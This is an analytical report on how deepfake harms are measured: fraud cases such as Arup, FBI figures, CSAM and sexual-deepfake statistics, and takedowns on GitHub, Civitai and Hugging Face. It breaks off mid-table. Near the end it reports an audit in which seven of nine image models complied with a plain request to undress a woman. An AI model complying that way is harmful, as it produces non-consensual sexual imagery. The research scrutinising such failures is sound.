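Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET, applied for real jobs using invented applicants. HCAMag's *She beat 261 applicants for the job. She wasn't real* reports that his first had a face from a free face-swapping site, a CV written by ChatGPT and a counterfeit passport. The fake applicant took a few hours to create and got through two rounds of interviews for a sales job paying £38,000.

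Moore spent four months preparing the second applicant, a female persona called Jackie Morris, using software that changed Moore's face and voice live, including a $50 voice tool. Morris was one of four people interviewed out of 262 applicants for a marketing job. Another program suggested answers to the spoken questions during the interview. Moore turned down job offers from both companies.

Moore's experiment, made public in June 2026, is better evidence that live fakes can deceive people, but it covers only two employers and one performer, who had 22 years of experience in crime prevention and research. Moore never told the companies, so nobody could ask the interviewers whether anything had seemed odd. The face swap was free, but a convincing fake person also required documents, social media accounts and a good interview.

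Employer surveys don't show how common this is. Morse reports that Pindrop, which sells fraud detection, found fake identities in roughly 100 of 827 applications for one of its own jobs, but an applicant can use a fake identity without using a deepfake. In a survey, about 17% of hiring managers said they had met candidates who used deepfakes, but they could report only the ones they noticed and may have mistaken a bad connection for a deepfake.

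### The Arup fraud

Arup, a British engineering company, lost HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) to fraudsters in Hong Kong early in 2024. An employee had received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer, inviting them to a video conference about confidential transactions. Dezeen reports that the employee was suspicious at first but felt reassured when they saw and heard what seemed to be familiar colleagues. The South China Morning Post reports that the police called the scam the first of its kind in Hong Kong.

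The employee then made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts and discovered the fraud only after speaking to head office. According to the police account in Construction Management, the criminals had made the fake colleagues from past video conferences. It is unclear from this account whether they swapped faces live or played prepared clips. Prepared clips would have been easier to make convincing, as long as the employee asked the fake colleagues few questions.

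Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, gave the fullest account from inside the company in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025). He called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering" and said that the criminals had not broken into any of Arup's systems. Afterwards, he used open-source software to make a live deepfake of himself in about 45 minutes, though it was not very convincing. His experiment shows that free tools existed, but it is not evidence that the criminals used them.

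CaraComp's *Deepfake Financial Fraud* (2026) reports that one bank lost even more, €95 million, to fraud using deepfakes of bosses. CaraComp sells face recognition software, and no official source appears to have confirmed the figure.

### Cases with no named software

Later investigations have revealed more about the criminals' methods but little about their software. *Deepfake Crypto Scams* (Stone, 2026) reports that in October 2024 Hong Kong police broke up a ring that had taken more than $46 million. Victims received a text from a stranger who claimed to have the wrong number, later saw an AI-made face on video calls, and put money into a fake cryptocurrency platform.

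In one campaign, North Korean hackers stole more than $400 million in cryptocurrency over 18 months, according to CyberSec24's *FBI Seizes Deepfake Video-Call Crypto Theft Network* (2026). They used stolen accounts to invite people to meetings, where they showed either recorded webcam footage of someone the victim knew or a deepfake of a prominent industry figure. They then pretended that the victim's audio was broken and sent a link that installed malware. CaraComp's *Deepfake Korea* (2026) describes the method as playing prerecorded clips. A recording of a real person requires no machine learning, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole $400 million to deepfakes.

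In August 2026 Spanish police announced the arrest of a man who had allegedly tried 38 times to impersonate 30 people in video identity checks. He allegedly wanted to obtain digital certificates, which people in Spain use to sign documents online. SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) reports that the software failed for a moment and showed his own face to the camera. Besides the software, the suspect had forged documents and more than 320 phone lines, many registered under stolen identities.

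The public accounts of all four cases, including Arup, do not appear to identify the software, which may have been open, commercial or custom-made. No prosecution seems to have named a tool either. This makes it very hard to estimate how much any particular release adds to the risk of fraud. In the Arup case, for example, outsiders can't tell whether the operator of a hosted service could have intervened.

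### What the official figures count

The *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, published in April 2026 by the FBI's centre for internet crime complaints, is the first to give separate figures for complaints that mention AI. The table compares losses in those complaints with all reported losses of the same kind.

| Type of crime, 2025 | Complaints that mention AI | Losses in those complaints | Share of all losses of this type |
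|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| All reported crime | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

The $893 million covers losses from all complaints the FBI labels "AI related", not only those involving deepfakes. The FBI applies the label if the information in a complaint refers to artificial intelligence at all. This includes complaints about messages written by chatbots, and could include complaints about a fake investment platform that only claimed to trade with AI. Investment fraud accounts for most of the money. Some of those scams use fake videos of celebrities, but the FBI does not separate them from scams that use only text.

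The figure also leaves out victims who never realised AI was involved, a point the FBI makes about investment fraud, where total losses exceeded $8 billion. The bureau did not collect the figure in earlier years, so it can't be used to tell whether AI-related losses are rising.

Business email compromise, in which criminals trick a company into sending money, is the category closest to the Arup case. The $30.3 million includes frauds that used only AI-written emails. Even with those included, one more fraud the size of Arup's would nearly double the total. The FBI also mentions losses of more than $5 million from "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, but it isn't clear from its wording whether all of them involved AI.

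The $12.6 million reported for employment fraud may consist largely of losses to job seekers, not to companies that hired a fake candidate. The FBI's chapter on AI describes applicants who fake their voices in interviews, but its definition of employment fraud covers people who believe they have a legitimate job and lose money. The FBI adds that fake applicants generally seem to want access to a company's network, and losses from that access may not appear in the complaint.

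The Consumer Federation of America estimates the true cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). This is about seven times the FBI's figure, and the federation's estimates for cryptocurrency losses and for all online crime are also about seven times the reported amounts. It therefore seems to have applied the same multiplier for unreported crime to all three. Victims may well underreport their losses, but the federation's calculation adds no separate evidence about AI.

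### The voice model that Microsoft withdrew

On August 25, 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice, an open-weight voice model that could generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between up to four speakers. Eleven days later, the company removed the code for generating speech. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) says people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but doesn't say what they had done or how many had done it. In its original notice, Microsoft had promised to keep the page disabled "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible".

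By then other people had copies. According to its GitHub page, brenth82's version of *VibeVoice* exists to preserve the code after Microsoft removed it. It also adds unofficial fine-tuning software, which developers may have had more reason to write after Microsoft's withdrawal. In August 2026 a larger version of the model, with voice cloning, was still available on Hugging Face as *VibeVoice-7B-hf*, repackaged for a standard software library.

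Microsoft's withdrawal was only partial. In May 2026 its page still linked to the weights of the smaller speech model, although the company had disabled the online demonstration. The removal may have put off people who wanted a working program from an official source, but nobody seems to have measured whether misuse fell.

Microsoft took a different approach with its next speech generator, released in December 2025. It supplied a selection of voices only as ready-made embeddings, partly to reduce the risk of deepfakes, and asked anyone who wanted a custom voice to contact the company. Users therefore had no easy way to make the model speak in somebody else's voice. Because the original release included this precaution, it also applies to copies of the model, although someone with enough skill might still find a way to add new voices.

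## 2019 to 2026: how much sexual deepfake abuse has been measured

Sexual deepfake abuse is harder to measure than the money companies lose to deepfakes, because victims may never learn that the pictures exist and people who make them on home computers leave no record for others to count. Researchers have therefore mainly counted videos on public websites, reports to hotlines, survey answers and incidents in the press. These counts show that the abuse is widespread and falls mostly on women and girls, but they do not give a total number of cases.

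### Videos on public websites

The first widely quoted count came from Deeptrace, a company that sold deepfake detection. In *The State of Deepfakes* (2019), it reported 14,678 deepfake videos online and classified 96% of them as non-consensual pornography. Security Hero, a website that reviews identity-protection products, reported 95,820 videos in *2023 State of Deepfakes* and put the pornographic share at 98%. Nearly everyone in the pornographic videos was a woman.

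Both companies searched places already known to hold deepfakes, including websites devoted to pornographic ones. Those sites collect and label their videos, which makes them easier to find than a parody on Facebook that may carry no label. If Deeptrace had missed 10,000 harmless clips, the true pornographic share would have been 57%. Its count of about 14,000 sexual videos is therefore more reliable than the percentage, and it is a minimum. The sixfold rise by 2023 is also hard to interpret, because a different company did the later count and may have searched more sites.

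The 96% figure from 2019 is still cited. In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) attribute it to a 2024 report. The exact match suggests that the 2024 report repeated the 2019 figure, so it should not count as a second measurement. Neither early count covered fake still images, which became much easier to make after 2022.

Public sites also give a distorted picture of who the victims are. Daffalla and colleagues cite a finding that 94% of the people in deepfake pornography work in entertainment. Strangers will watch a fake of an actor, but a fake of a classmate interests mainly people who know her, who are more likely to share it in private messages. Kamachee and colleagues report a finding by the company ActiveFence that online threads about making sexual fakes of private individuals rose by 400% between 2022 and 2023. Without the number of threads,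 it is impossible to tell how many more there were.

In 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, improved on counts of videos by starting from a list of people, which makes it possible to calculate a rate. According to Ding and colleagues, it searched eleven deepfake pornography sites for members of Congress and found tens of thousands of items depicting 26 of them, 25 of whom were women. Congress had about 150 women and 385 men at the time, so the sites carried fakes of roughly one woman in six and one man in 385. These rates apply only to politicians and to those eleven sites.

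Part of the gender imbalance came from limits in the early tools. Ding and colleagues describe a 2019 undressing app that could not produce pictures of men because its developer had trained it only on pictures of women.

### The American hotline and its single checkbox

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, runs the CyberTipline, which takes reports of suspected child sexual exploitation from the public and online companies. Reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. Kamachee and colleagues note that this category includes grooming guides and nudify apps as well as pictures.

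Published totals for 2025 differ widely. The New York Times reported in July that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year. The article's headline was about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gave more than 1.5 million for the whole year. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives the current figure of more than 400,000.

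Before training its AI models, Amazon scanned pictures and videos from the public web for CSAM and reported anything suspicious. It submitted 380,000 of the 485,000 reports in the first half of 2025. Amazon says none of them concerned AI-generated material, so at least 78% of the total involved no AI-generated CSAM. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn blames both Amazon and the reporting form for the confusion. The form had one checkbox labelled "Generative AI", which companies ticked for anything from a newly generated picture to an old photograph found in training data.

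Most of Amazon's 1,098,047 reports that year did not involve CSAM of any kind. Amazon had set its scanner to accept loose matches so that it would miss as little as possible. Face recognition users have to make the same choice when they set a match threshold. When people later checked the reports, they confirmed only 4,376, or 0.4%, and Amazon retracted the rest. The retractions probably explain why NCMEC's total fell from 1.5 million to just over 400,000.

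The 2024 figure may have the same flaw. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports that year. If it ticked the box on all of them, those reports made up 46% of the 67,000, and the real rise from 2023 was about half as large as it looks.

NCMEC now divides the 2025 reports by what companies told it.

| What the report described | Number of reports, 2025 |
|---|---|
| A connection with AI, but not what the AI did | More than 200,000 |
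| A user altering or otherwise using an AI tool on a CSAM file, without a text prompt | More than 145,000 |
| A user uploading a file and typing prompts to try to generate CSAM | More than 30,000 |
| CSAM found in training data | More than 12,000 |
| A user generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | More than 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, for example through chat | More than 3,000 |

Only the 7,000 reports in the fifth row clearly describe finished AI-generated material. The second and third rows describe serious conduct, but a hosted service may have refused the request, so these rows don't show how many new images were made. About half of all the reports contain no information about the role of AI. The count for that group has changed. NCMEC's March breakdown put it at 133,000, which left roughly 70,000 reports unexplained.

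Childlight, a research institute, calculated that AI-related reports rose by more than 8,400% between 2023 and 2025. The arithmetic is right, but EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) includes Childlight's caution that reporting practices can create the appearance of a surge. The number of reports also doesn't measure the number of victims, since one picture may prompt several reports and one report may contain hundreds of pictures.

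Counting files avoids some of these problems. NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 pictures and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025, while the companies that submitted the material labelled just over 11,000. The count of identified victims is the firmest figure, though also the smallest. In 2024 and 2025, investigators identified more than 275 children as direct victims of AI-generated CSAM, many of them abused in this way by someone they knew.

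Companies can report only what they detect, so the CyberTipline can't be used to rank tools by how much abuse they enable. An operator that scans every upload to its hosted model will file thousands of reports, a careless operator will file few, and no reports will come from the use of an open-weight model on a private computer. OpenAI's 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025, second only to Amazon's total, may reflect OpenAI's diligence, its size or the behaviour of its users.

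### What lies behind a rise of 26,362%

Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, review suspected abuse material and decide whether it breaks UK law, so IWF's figures are smaller than NCMEC's and much easier to interpret. In January 2026, IWF announced that AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse had risen by 26,362% in a year. IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026) reports 13 such videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. The final count for 2025 was 3,443.

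The same charity's other figures for the same year moved very differently. The last row comes from subtracting the videos from the combined total.

| What IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated videos | 13 | 3,443 | +26,385% |
| Reports containing realistic AI-generated material | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| AI-generated images and videos together | About 7,040 | 8,029 | +14% |
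| AI-generated still images | About 7,030 | About 4,590 | −35% |

The combined total is from IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026), and the number of reports is from IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The percentage increase is very large partly because the count started at only 13. But 3,443 videos is still a serious number, about 5% of all the criminal videos that analysts assessed that year. Of the AI-generated videos, 65% fell into the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the others.

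Better video generators probably caused most of the jump. In IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*, an analyst says the first examples, in early 2024, were adult pornography with a known child victim's face swapped in. A fully synthetic video soon followed, but it looked more like a choppy series of photographs. By 2025 analysts were seeing realistic videos of known victims in scenes that had never happened. The number had already risen sharply by the middle of that year, when The Japan Times reported 1,286 videos in six months, up from two in the same period of 2024.

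The fall in still images does not show that people made fewer of them, because the charity counts what its analysts find, not a random sample of the internet, and one large collection can change a year's total. In the first half of 2026, analysts confirmed 6,310 images, 40% more than the 4,512 in all of 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). That is also about 1.8 times the half-yearly average for 2024, so the number confirmed has risen overall since 2024 despite the fall in 2025. Where analysts recorded age and sex, 98% of the images showed girls.

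Analysts are also finding it harder to tell which pictures are AI-generated. They used to look for an overly polished appearance, but this no longer worked in 2025, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. Some AI-generated pictures have probably been counted as photographs, and this will happen more as generators improve.

The charity and the counselling service Childline also run Report Remove, which lets under-18s in the UK ask for sexual images of themselves to be blocked. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* gives 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, against 397 in all of 2025. These figures are closer to a count of victims, because each report comes from a child who recognised their own face. But the children were reporting a suspicion, and some of the pictures may have been made with ordinary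 photo editing. By the end of June, analysts had acted on 268 reports of suspected fakes that they confirmed as illegal abuse material, according to ESCB, a British child-safeguarding board. The analysts were judging whether each picture was illegal, which they could do without knowing how it was made.

### Asking people directly

Researchers can use surveys to reach victims who never contacted a hotline and to ask people whether they have made such pictures themselves. For *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries. Of these, 2.2% reported having been victims of sexual deepfakes or similar fakes, and 1.8% reported such behaviour towards someone else.

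Rates among young people appear to be higher. For *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), the American child-safety organisation Thorn surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20. About 6% said they had been a victim, and 2% said they had made a fake nude of someone. In February 2026 UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, published a study of 11 countries. It estimated that at least 1.2 million children had had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes in the previous year. In the worst-affected countries, the rate was one child in 25. The 1.2 million figure must be a projection from a much smaller sample.

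These rates are low enough for a few wrong answers to matter. In Thorn's survey, 6% is about 72 people. If one respondent in 50 said yes because they misunderstood the question or were joking, that would account for 24 of the 72. The 2% who admitted making a fake are only about 24 people, so chance alone could move that figure by almost a percentage point. The rates could also be too low, because people may deny making such pictures, even in an anonymous survey, and a victim who has never seen the picture will answer no. The surveys also differ in age group, country and period, so the higher figures for teenagers don't show that the abuse grew between 2023 and 2026.

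Even so, they suggest that publicly reported cases are a tiny fraction of the total. According to Daffalla and colleagues, WIRED and the publication Indicator found publicly reported incidents at 90 schools since 2023, involving more than 600 students. The United States alone has about 21 million people aged 13 to 17. If 1% of them had been depicted, a sixth of Thorn's rate, there would be 210,000 victims.

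School incidents reach the press when a parent complains, the police get involved or a victim speaks publicly. Many schools prefer to handle them quietly, and pupils may not tell an adult. The count of 90 is therefore useless as an estimate of how often this happens, but it does consist of incidents that reporters could check, which the surveys cannot offer. The average of nearly seven students per school also shows that the cases that become public often involve a group of victims, since one boy with an app can make pictures of half the girls in his class in an evening.

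### What the pictures do to people

In 2018, someone made a fake pornographic video of the Indian investigative journalist Rana Ayyub after she spoke publicly about a rape case. Ayyub later wrote in HuffPost that the video spread across the country by phone, that strangers published her number, and that she went to hospital with heart palpitations. She also became much more cautious about what she posted. The video was a crude, first-generation face swap, but people who wanted to humiliate her could use it without it being good enough to fool an expert.

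Ding and colleagues cite studies of victims that found psychological, physical, financial and reputational harm, and a "gendered chilling effect" in which women withdraw from online spaces because they fear harassment. Withdrawing can reduce the income of journalists, politicians and anyone who finds customers online. Lost job opportunities are harder to document, because an employer who finds the pictures can turn an applicant down without mentioning them.

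Daffalla and colleagues cite research in which the public judged the harm of sexual deepfakes more leniently when the victim was a celebrity. They also cite the argument that treating such abuse as a normal consequence of being visible discourages victims from seeking help.

Extortion is a particular danger for children. Blackmailers used to have to trick a child into sending a real nude picture. NCMEC has seen cases in which the child refused, and the offender then made a fake nude and threatened to use it unless the child sent real ones or paid. Refusing to send a picture, as adults have long advised children to do, therefore no longer removes the threat. The blackmailer in these cases is usually a stranger, whereas many of the 275 identified victims knew the offender.

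AI tools also cause new harm to people abused long ago. IWF analysts have found new AI-generated videos of known victims, often showing worse abuse than the original recordings. The victim may now be an adult who had hoped the pictures would eventually stop circulating.

These accounts show what the abuse can do, but not how often each effect occurs. Researchers can interview only people who know about the pictures and are willing to talk about them. Both the people hurt worst and those who were barely bothered may choose not to take part.

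### Tracing a picture to a tool

Almost none of this evidence shows which software was used. Analysts usually can't tell from a finished picture which model made it, hotline analysts have no legal need to find out, and a teenager who receives a fake of herself has no way to know. Sexual deepfakes increased after Stable Diffusion appeared, which suggests that it contributed, but nudify apps, hosted chatbots and public awareness all grew in the same years.

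IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* attributes many of the images to people with powerful hardware and methods that can take months to learn. But IWF's page on videos describes websites that need only one photograph of a child and no skill. These accounts can both be true, because dedicated offenders who share their work on forums may account for much of what analysts find, while people who use a website to target someone they know have less reason to publish the result.

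The analysts observed that offenders make and share models of known victims, so that others can generate their own pictures of the same child. Sharing a model works only if the recipients can run it themselves, outside any company's control. This observation therefore shows that open-weight models play some part in this abuse, but it does not show how large a part.

Academic studies have come closest by examining model hosts. Hawkins and colleagues counted downloadable models of real people. Their count shows that people prepared open-weight models to imitate particular women, but not what they then made. The posted pictures that Wagner and Cetinic studied can't show this either, because the site prohibited sexual images of real people. Request logs from a host such as Hugging Face are more direct evidence, because they record what someone asked a model to draw.

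Kamachee and colleagues link sexual video content to a few families of open-weight models. They looked at more than 50 websites, apps, chat servers and Telegram groups, but most offered no way to count models or videos. Their results therefore describe places where people openly discuss and label their models. The results would not include nudify apps that hide their model or hosted models whose users have no reason to name them.

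Grok is the main exception to the attribution problem. Its pictures appeared publicly under its own name, which made possible the estimate in CCDH's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). Such estimates do not show that hosted models cause more abuse than open-weight ones, because the most visible tool is not necessarily the most harmful.

Watermarks could help identify pictures from some other hosted models. Amazon puts an invisible mark in every picture its own image models generate and offers a way to check for it. The mark can show that a picture came from Amazon, but its absence shows much less, since the picture could have come from any tool that doesn't add one.

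To find out how much abuse depends on open-weight models, researchers would need a random sample of confirmed cases from police, schools and support services, rather than a sample of websites. They would then need to identify the tool used in each case from seized devices, payment records or the account that made the picture. Police sometimes already have this information. Kamachee and colleagues mention dozens of arrests in early 2025 connected with one online community devoted to AI-generated CSAM. A useful record would list the app, the model inside it and any add-on separately, because a hosted app may run an open-weight model. It would also separate wholly synthetic pictures from altered photographs of identifiable children, as Childlight recommends.

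About 385 independent cases would be enough to estimate the share involving open-weight models to within five percentage points, 19 times out of 20. NCMEC's 275 identified victims would give a margin of about six points if they were a random sample. But investigators find some offenders more easily than others, and one offender may have many victims.

Knowing which tool someone used would not show its marginal risk, meaning how much abuse it added. Someone who used an open-weight model might have used a website or a photo editor without it, or might have done nothing. Researchers could learn more by comparing the number of new victims before and after a popular tool disappears, using a similar group of people who never had access to it as a control. They would need to start counting before the tool disappeared.

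## 2019 to 2026: what code and model hosts removed, and what came back

Popular tools for making sexual deepfakes have disappeared from GitHub, Civitai and Hugging Face several times since 2019, and copies have usually turned up elsewhere. The removals probably put off some casual users, but hardly anyone has measured how many. Hugging Face also runs models for visitors on its own processors, so it could stop some abuse as it happens, but an audit in July 2026 found almost no safeguards there.

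### GitHub judges a project by its purpose

In June 2019 the maker of an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes withdrew it after a public outcry. Others posted versions of its code on GitHub, which soon removed several. According to Slashdot's *GitHub Removed Open Source Versions of 'Deepfakes' Porn App*, a spokesperson said that GitHub did not proactively monitor user posts but did investigate reports of abuse. The Daily Dot reported that the apps kept spreading elsewhere. GitHub left general face-swapping code up, including one of the earliest projects, which Gorwa and Veale still found there in 2023.

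GitHub had no specific rule on deepfake tools until 2024. That April, NCOSE (2024), an American group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, accused it of lax enforcement and reported a 20% rise in "nudification" projects on the site. The same month, GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) put forward a ban on projects that are designed for or encourage making non-consensual intimate imagery or disinformation.

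Programmers had 30 days to comment, and GitHub's *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools* records their objections. One asked whether Stable Diffusion would have to be removed. GitHub's staff replied that general-purpose tools and honest research could stay, and compared the rule to their malware policy, which allows security research but not projects being used in active attacks. The programmer pointed out that people commonly make deepfakes with Stable Diffusion, so exempting it would leave the rule largely ineffective. Another asked what would happen if a tool's maker marketed it as something else. The staff answered that the ban would still make tools "configured for harm" much less available to a mass audience.

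GitHub judges a project's purpose by its configuration, marketing and documentation, the websites it links to and the help its maintainers give users. In an early test, the developer of DeepFaceLab wrote in the discussion that GitHub had threatened to remove the project within three days and had asked for the removal of links to a sexual deepfake forum. The developer complained that researchers need public code to train deepfake detectors, and threatened to offer a new face-swapping method only to "VIP customers". GitHub said it wanted the project to stay public with a few changes. The changes it described would not have altered what the program could do. GitHub disabled the project's page that August.

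Anyone who has copied a project with Git, the software GitHub is built on, normally has all of its code and history and can publish it again. No study appears to trace how many copies of DeepFaceLab survived. Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, searched GitHub for "deepfake" and found 7,200 projects. They say that most could generate explicit content, but the search also returns detection software, so 7,200 is not a count of abusive tools. They also list DeepFaceLab as the most popular generator, with 17,200 stars from users. GitHub had already disabled its page, so that figure may come from an older source.

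Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, collected 23,947 image models that their makers advertised for purposes restricted by at least one large model host, mostly sexual content and copyrighted characters. They searched GitHub for the models' names and found 1,102 projects that used 216 of them. Only 15 of the projects were designed for harmful services. Most of the others that they could classify were general tools, which GitHub's rule exempts, such as programs for building image-making workflows. Only six projects stored any of the models' files, and the models themselves were on other sites.

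### Civitai and the payment companies

When Civitai still allowed models of real people, users could offer payment for new models and pictures. Some requests for a real person's likeness carried a notice that allowed only non-sexual, non-commercial use and explained how the person could have the request removed, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026).

Civitai also ran its own image generator, where it could check prompts. In 2023, after an investigation by the technology news site 404 Media, it began to block prompts that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms. 404 Media tested the filter and found that it blocked requests for nudes of two famous singers but still allowed sexual images of other celebrities. OctoML, which supplied the computing power, then ended its business with Civitai.

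Payment companies had more influence than the press or the suppliers of computing. A website that sells subscriptions or credits needs a processor to handle its customers' cards, and the processor can refuse without going to court or proving that anyone broke the law. On April 23, 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned several kinds of extreme sexual content. It also stopped users from earning money with the likenesses of real people and made content that used those likenesses harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

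A month later, Civitai banned every model and image based on a real person, even those suitable for children. In its *Policy Update* (2025) of May 22, it wrote that specialist payment companies required the change before they would continue talks, and that it had to finish within the week. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe. The Take It Down Act, an American law against publishing nonconsensual intimate images, had been in force for three days.

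Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, which fits the growth that Hawkins and colleagues had measured up to the end of 2024.

Payment companies got this result faster than any regulator, but the ban removed parodies of politicians along with models that people used for abuse. A company can also find other ways to take money. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports that Civitai had turned to cryptocurrency after mainstream processors withdrew.

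### The copies on Hugging Face

Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their models before it deleted them. Users had already begun organising an archive on the chat service Discord, and some shared software for copying models to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that more than 5,000 models of real people were on Hugging Face by July 2025. These were about a tenth of the models Civitai had deleted. The count is a minimum, because a reporter found the copies by looking up the deleted models in a public index the archivists had built.

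Most of the copies had uninformative names, such as "Test model", so a search for an actor's name on Hugging Face would not find them. The archivists' index, a separate website, lists each copy with its old name, old address and hash, a code calculated from the file's contents. Hugging Face could also use hashes to check new uploads against a list of files that Civitai had removed. Wang and colleagues recommend that hosts share such lists. This would catch only exact copies, because any change to a file changes its hash.

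Hugging Face's policy prohibited sexual content "created without explicit consent" but did not prohibit models of real people. An add-on that could put an actor's face in any scene therefore broke no explicit rule unless something tied it to sexual use, as was often the case. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models with pornographic file names, including one for making sexual images of an actor with a teenage appearance, which had been available for almost five months. Transformer sent Hugging Face the models' addresses. By July 24, 2025, the company had removed only some of them and had not banned the few users who had uploaded most of them. A spokesperson said its team was always working to identify such content and asked people to report it.

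Many copies of prohibited models were still on Hugging Face in 2026. Wang and colleagues, whose data run to the end of May, traced links from the archive to 3,820 files there, in 942 collections uploaded by 424 accounts. Four in five collections had no description or an empty one. Many of the files have nothing to do with real people. Because so few accounts uploaded them, Hugging Face could break a large share of the archive's links by acting against several hundred users.

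### Did the ban reduce use?

The surviving copies show only that people who know where to look can still get many of the banned models. Two studies measured how many of the archive's models were no longer available from their original host. Wang and colleagues found 12%, or 997 models that Civitai had removed but anyone could still download, while *From Celebrities to Anyone* found 63%. Wang and colleagues searched by keyword for every kind of restricted model, and only 4% of their collection imitated real people. The 63% figure comes from explicit models that users of the forum 4chan recommended to each other in early 2026. Most of those imitated a particular person, which Civitai had banned.

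Wang and colleagues found that 79% of the restricted models that appeared on the archive in April 2025 arrived on April 24, the day after Civitai's first rule change. They suggest that the change influenced where developers chose to publish. But the archive copies everything from other sites, so one large import by its operators would explain the single-day jump better than thousands of separate decisions.

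The number of new restricted models on Civitai itself barely fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May. These figures are weak evidence about the effect of the ban on real people, because the ban came only in the last ten days of May and affected a small part of what Wang and colleagues counted.

For a more rigorous comparison, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied a different event. On April 28, 2025, the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, and a week later one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes closed after losing a service provider. They examined three other forums over 48 weeks and estimated how many fakes people would have posted without these events. This method, called synthetic control, predicts activity from other kinds of pornography on the same forum:

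expected fakes in a week = w₁ × (posts in genre 1) + w₂ × (posts in genre 2) + …

The weights w are chosen so that the prediction matches the actual number of fakes before the events. Any gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect. The actual number rose above the prediction on all three forums, though on one the rise began before the events. If both events had discouraged people, the number would have fallen below the prediction.

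Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the activity moved and did not shrink. Their evidence is better for the move than for the lack of shrinkage. They measured the forums that survived, so a gain there could be smaller than the loss from the closed site. Some of the rise might also have happened without the closure, because AI tools were improving quickly, which would increase the number of fakes but not of ordinary pornography. Civitai's ban came only 17 days after the closure, too soon for this comparison to separate the effects of the two events.

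A similar design could test whether Civitai's ban reduced use of the models. Models of some people disappeared completely, while models of others came back on Hugging Face. If the ban worked, the number of new fakes of the first group should have fallen relative to the second. Researchers would have to match the two groups by how often users had downloaded their models before May 2025, because archivists probably saved the most popular ones first. Monthly download figures from both hosts would show more directly how much demand moved to the copies, but not what people did with models they already had.

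I expect such a study would find a real but limited effect. The archive can preserve old models, but Civitai was also where thousands of new ones reached users every month. However, many people no longer need a model of their target. *From Celebrities to Anyone* identified 24,105 sexual fakes on 4chan, and 56% of them showed people who were not celebrities. Tools that work from a single photograph can make such fakes, and the ban did not affect those tools.

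### What visitors asked Hugging Face's demonstrations to do

Besides storing files, Hugging Face hosts Spaces, demonstrations that let anyone run a model through a web page without installing anything. There were 1.5 million Spaces by July 2026. That month Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) published *Unmoderated by Design*, a three-part audit for AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates technology companies.

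One review collected the most-liked Hugging Face Spaces in 14 categories, up to 100 in each, and used a language model to read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% of nearly 500 Spaces checked the finished picture, and none checked the user's prompt or uploaded photograph. The review covered only the code written by each Space's author, so it could have missed a safeguard inside the model.

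They then tested whether the models behind the top image-editing Spaces in Hugging Face's default ranking would make such pictures. They gave each model a picture of a woman who does not exist and asked it in six plain words to undress her. Seven of the nine complied. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests. Nine models are a small sample, but they are the ones a visitor is most likely to come across.

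Finally, the researchers published image-editing Spaces, which they did not advertise as sexual, and recorded what people asked for. The Spaces always returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week they received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. Another AI model sorted the requests, and the researchers checked some of its decisions by hand. The numbers in the last column are calculated from the published percentages.

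| Type of request | Share | Out of | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% | All requests | 789 |
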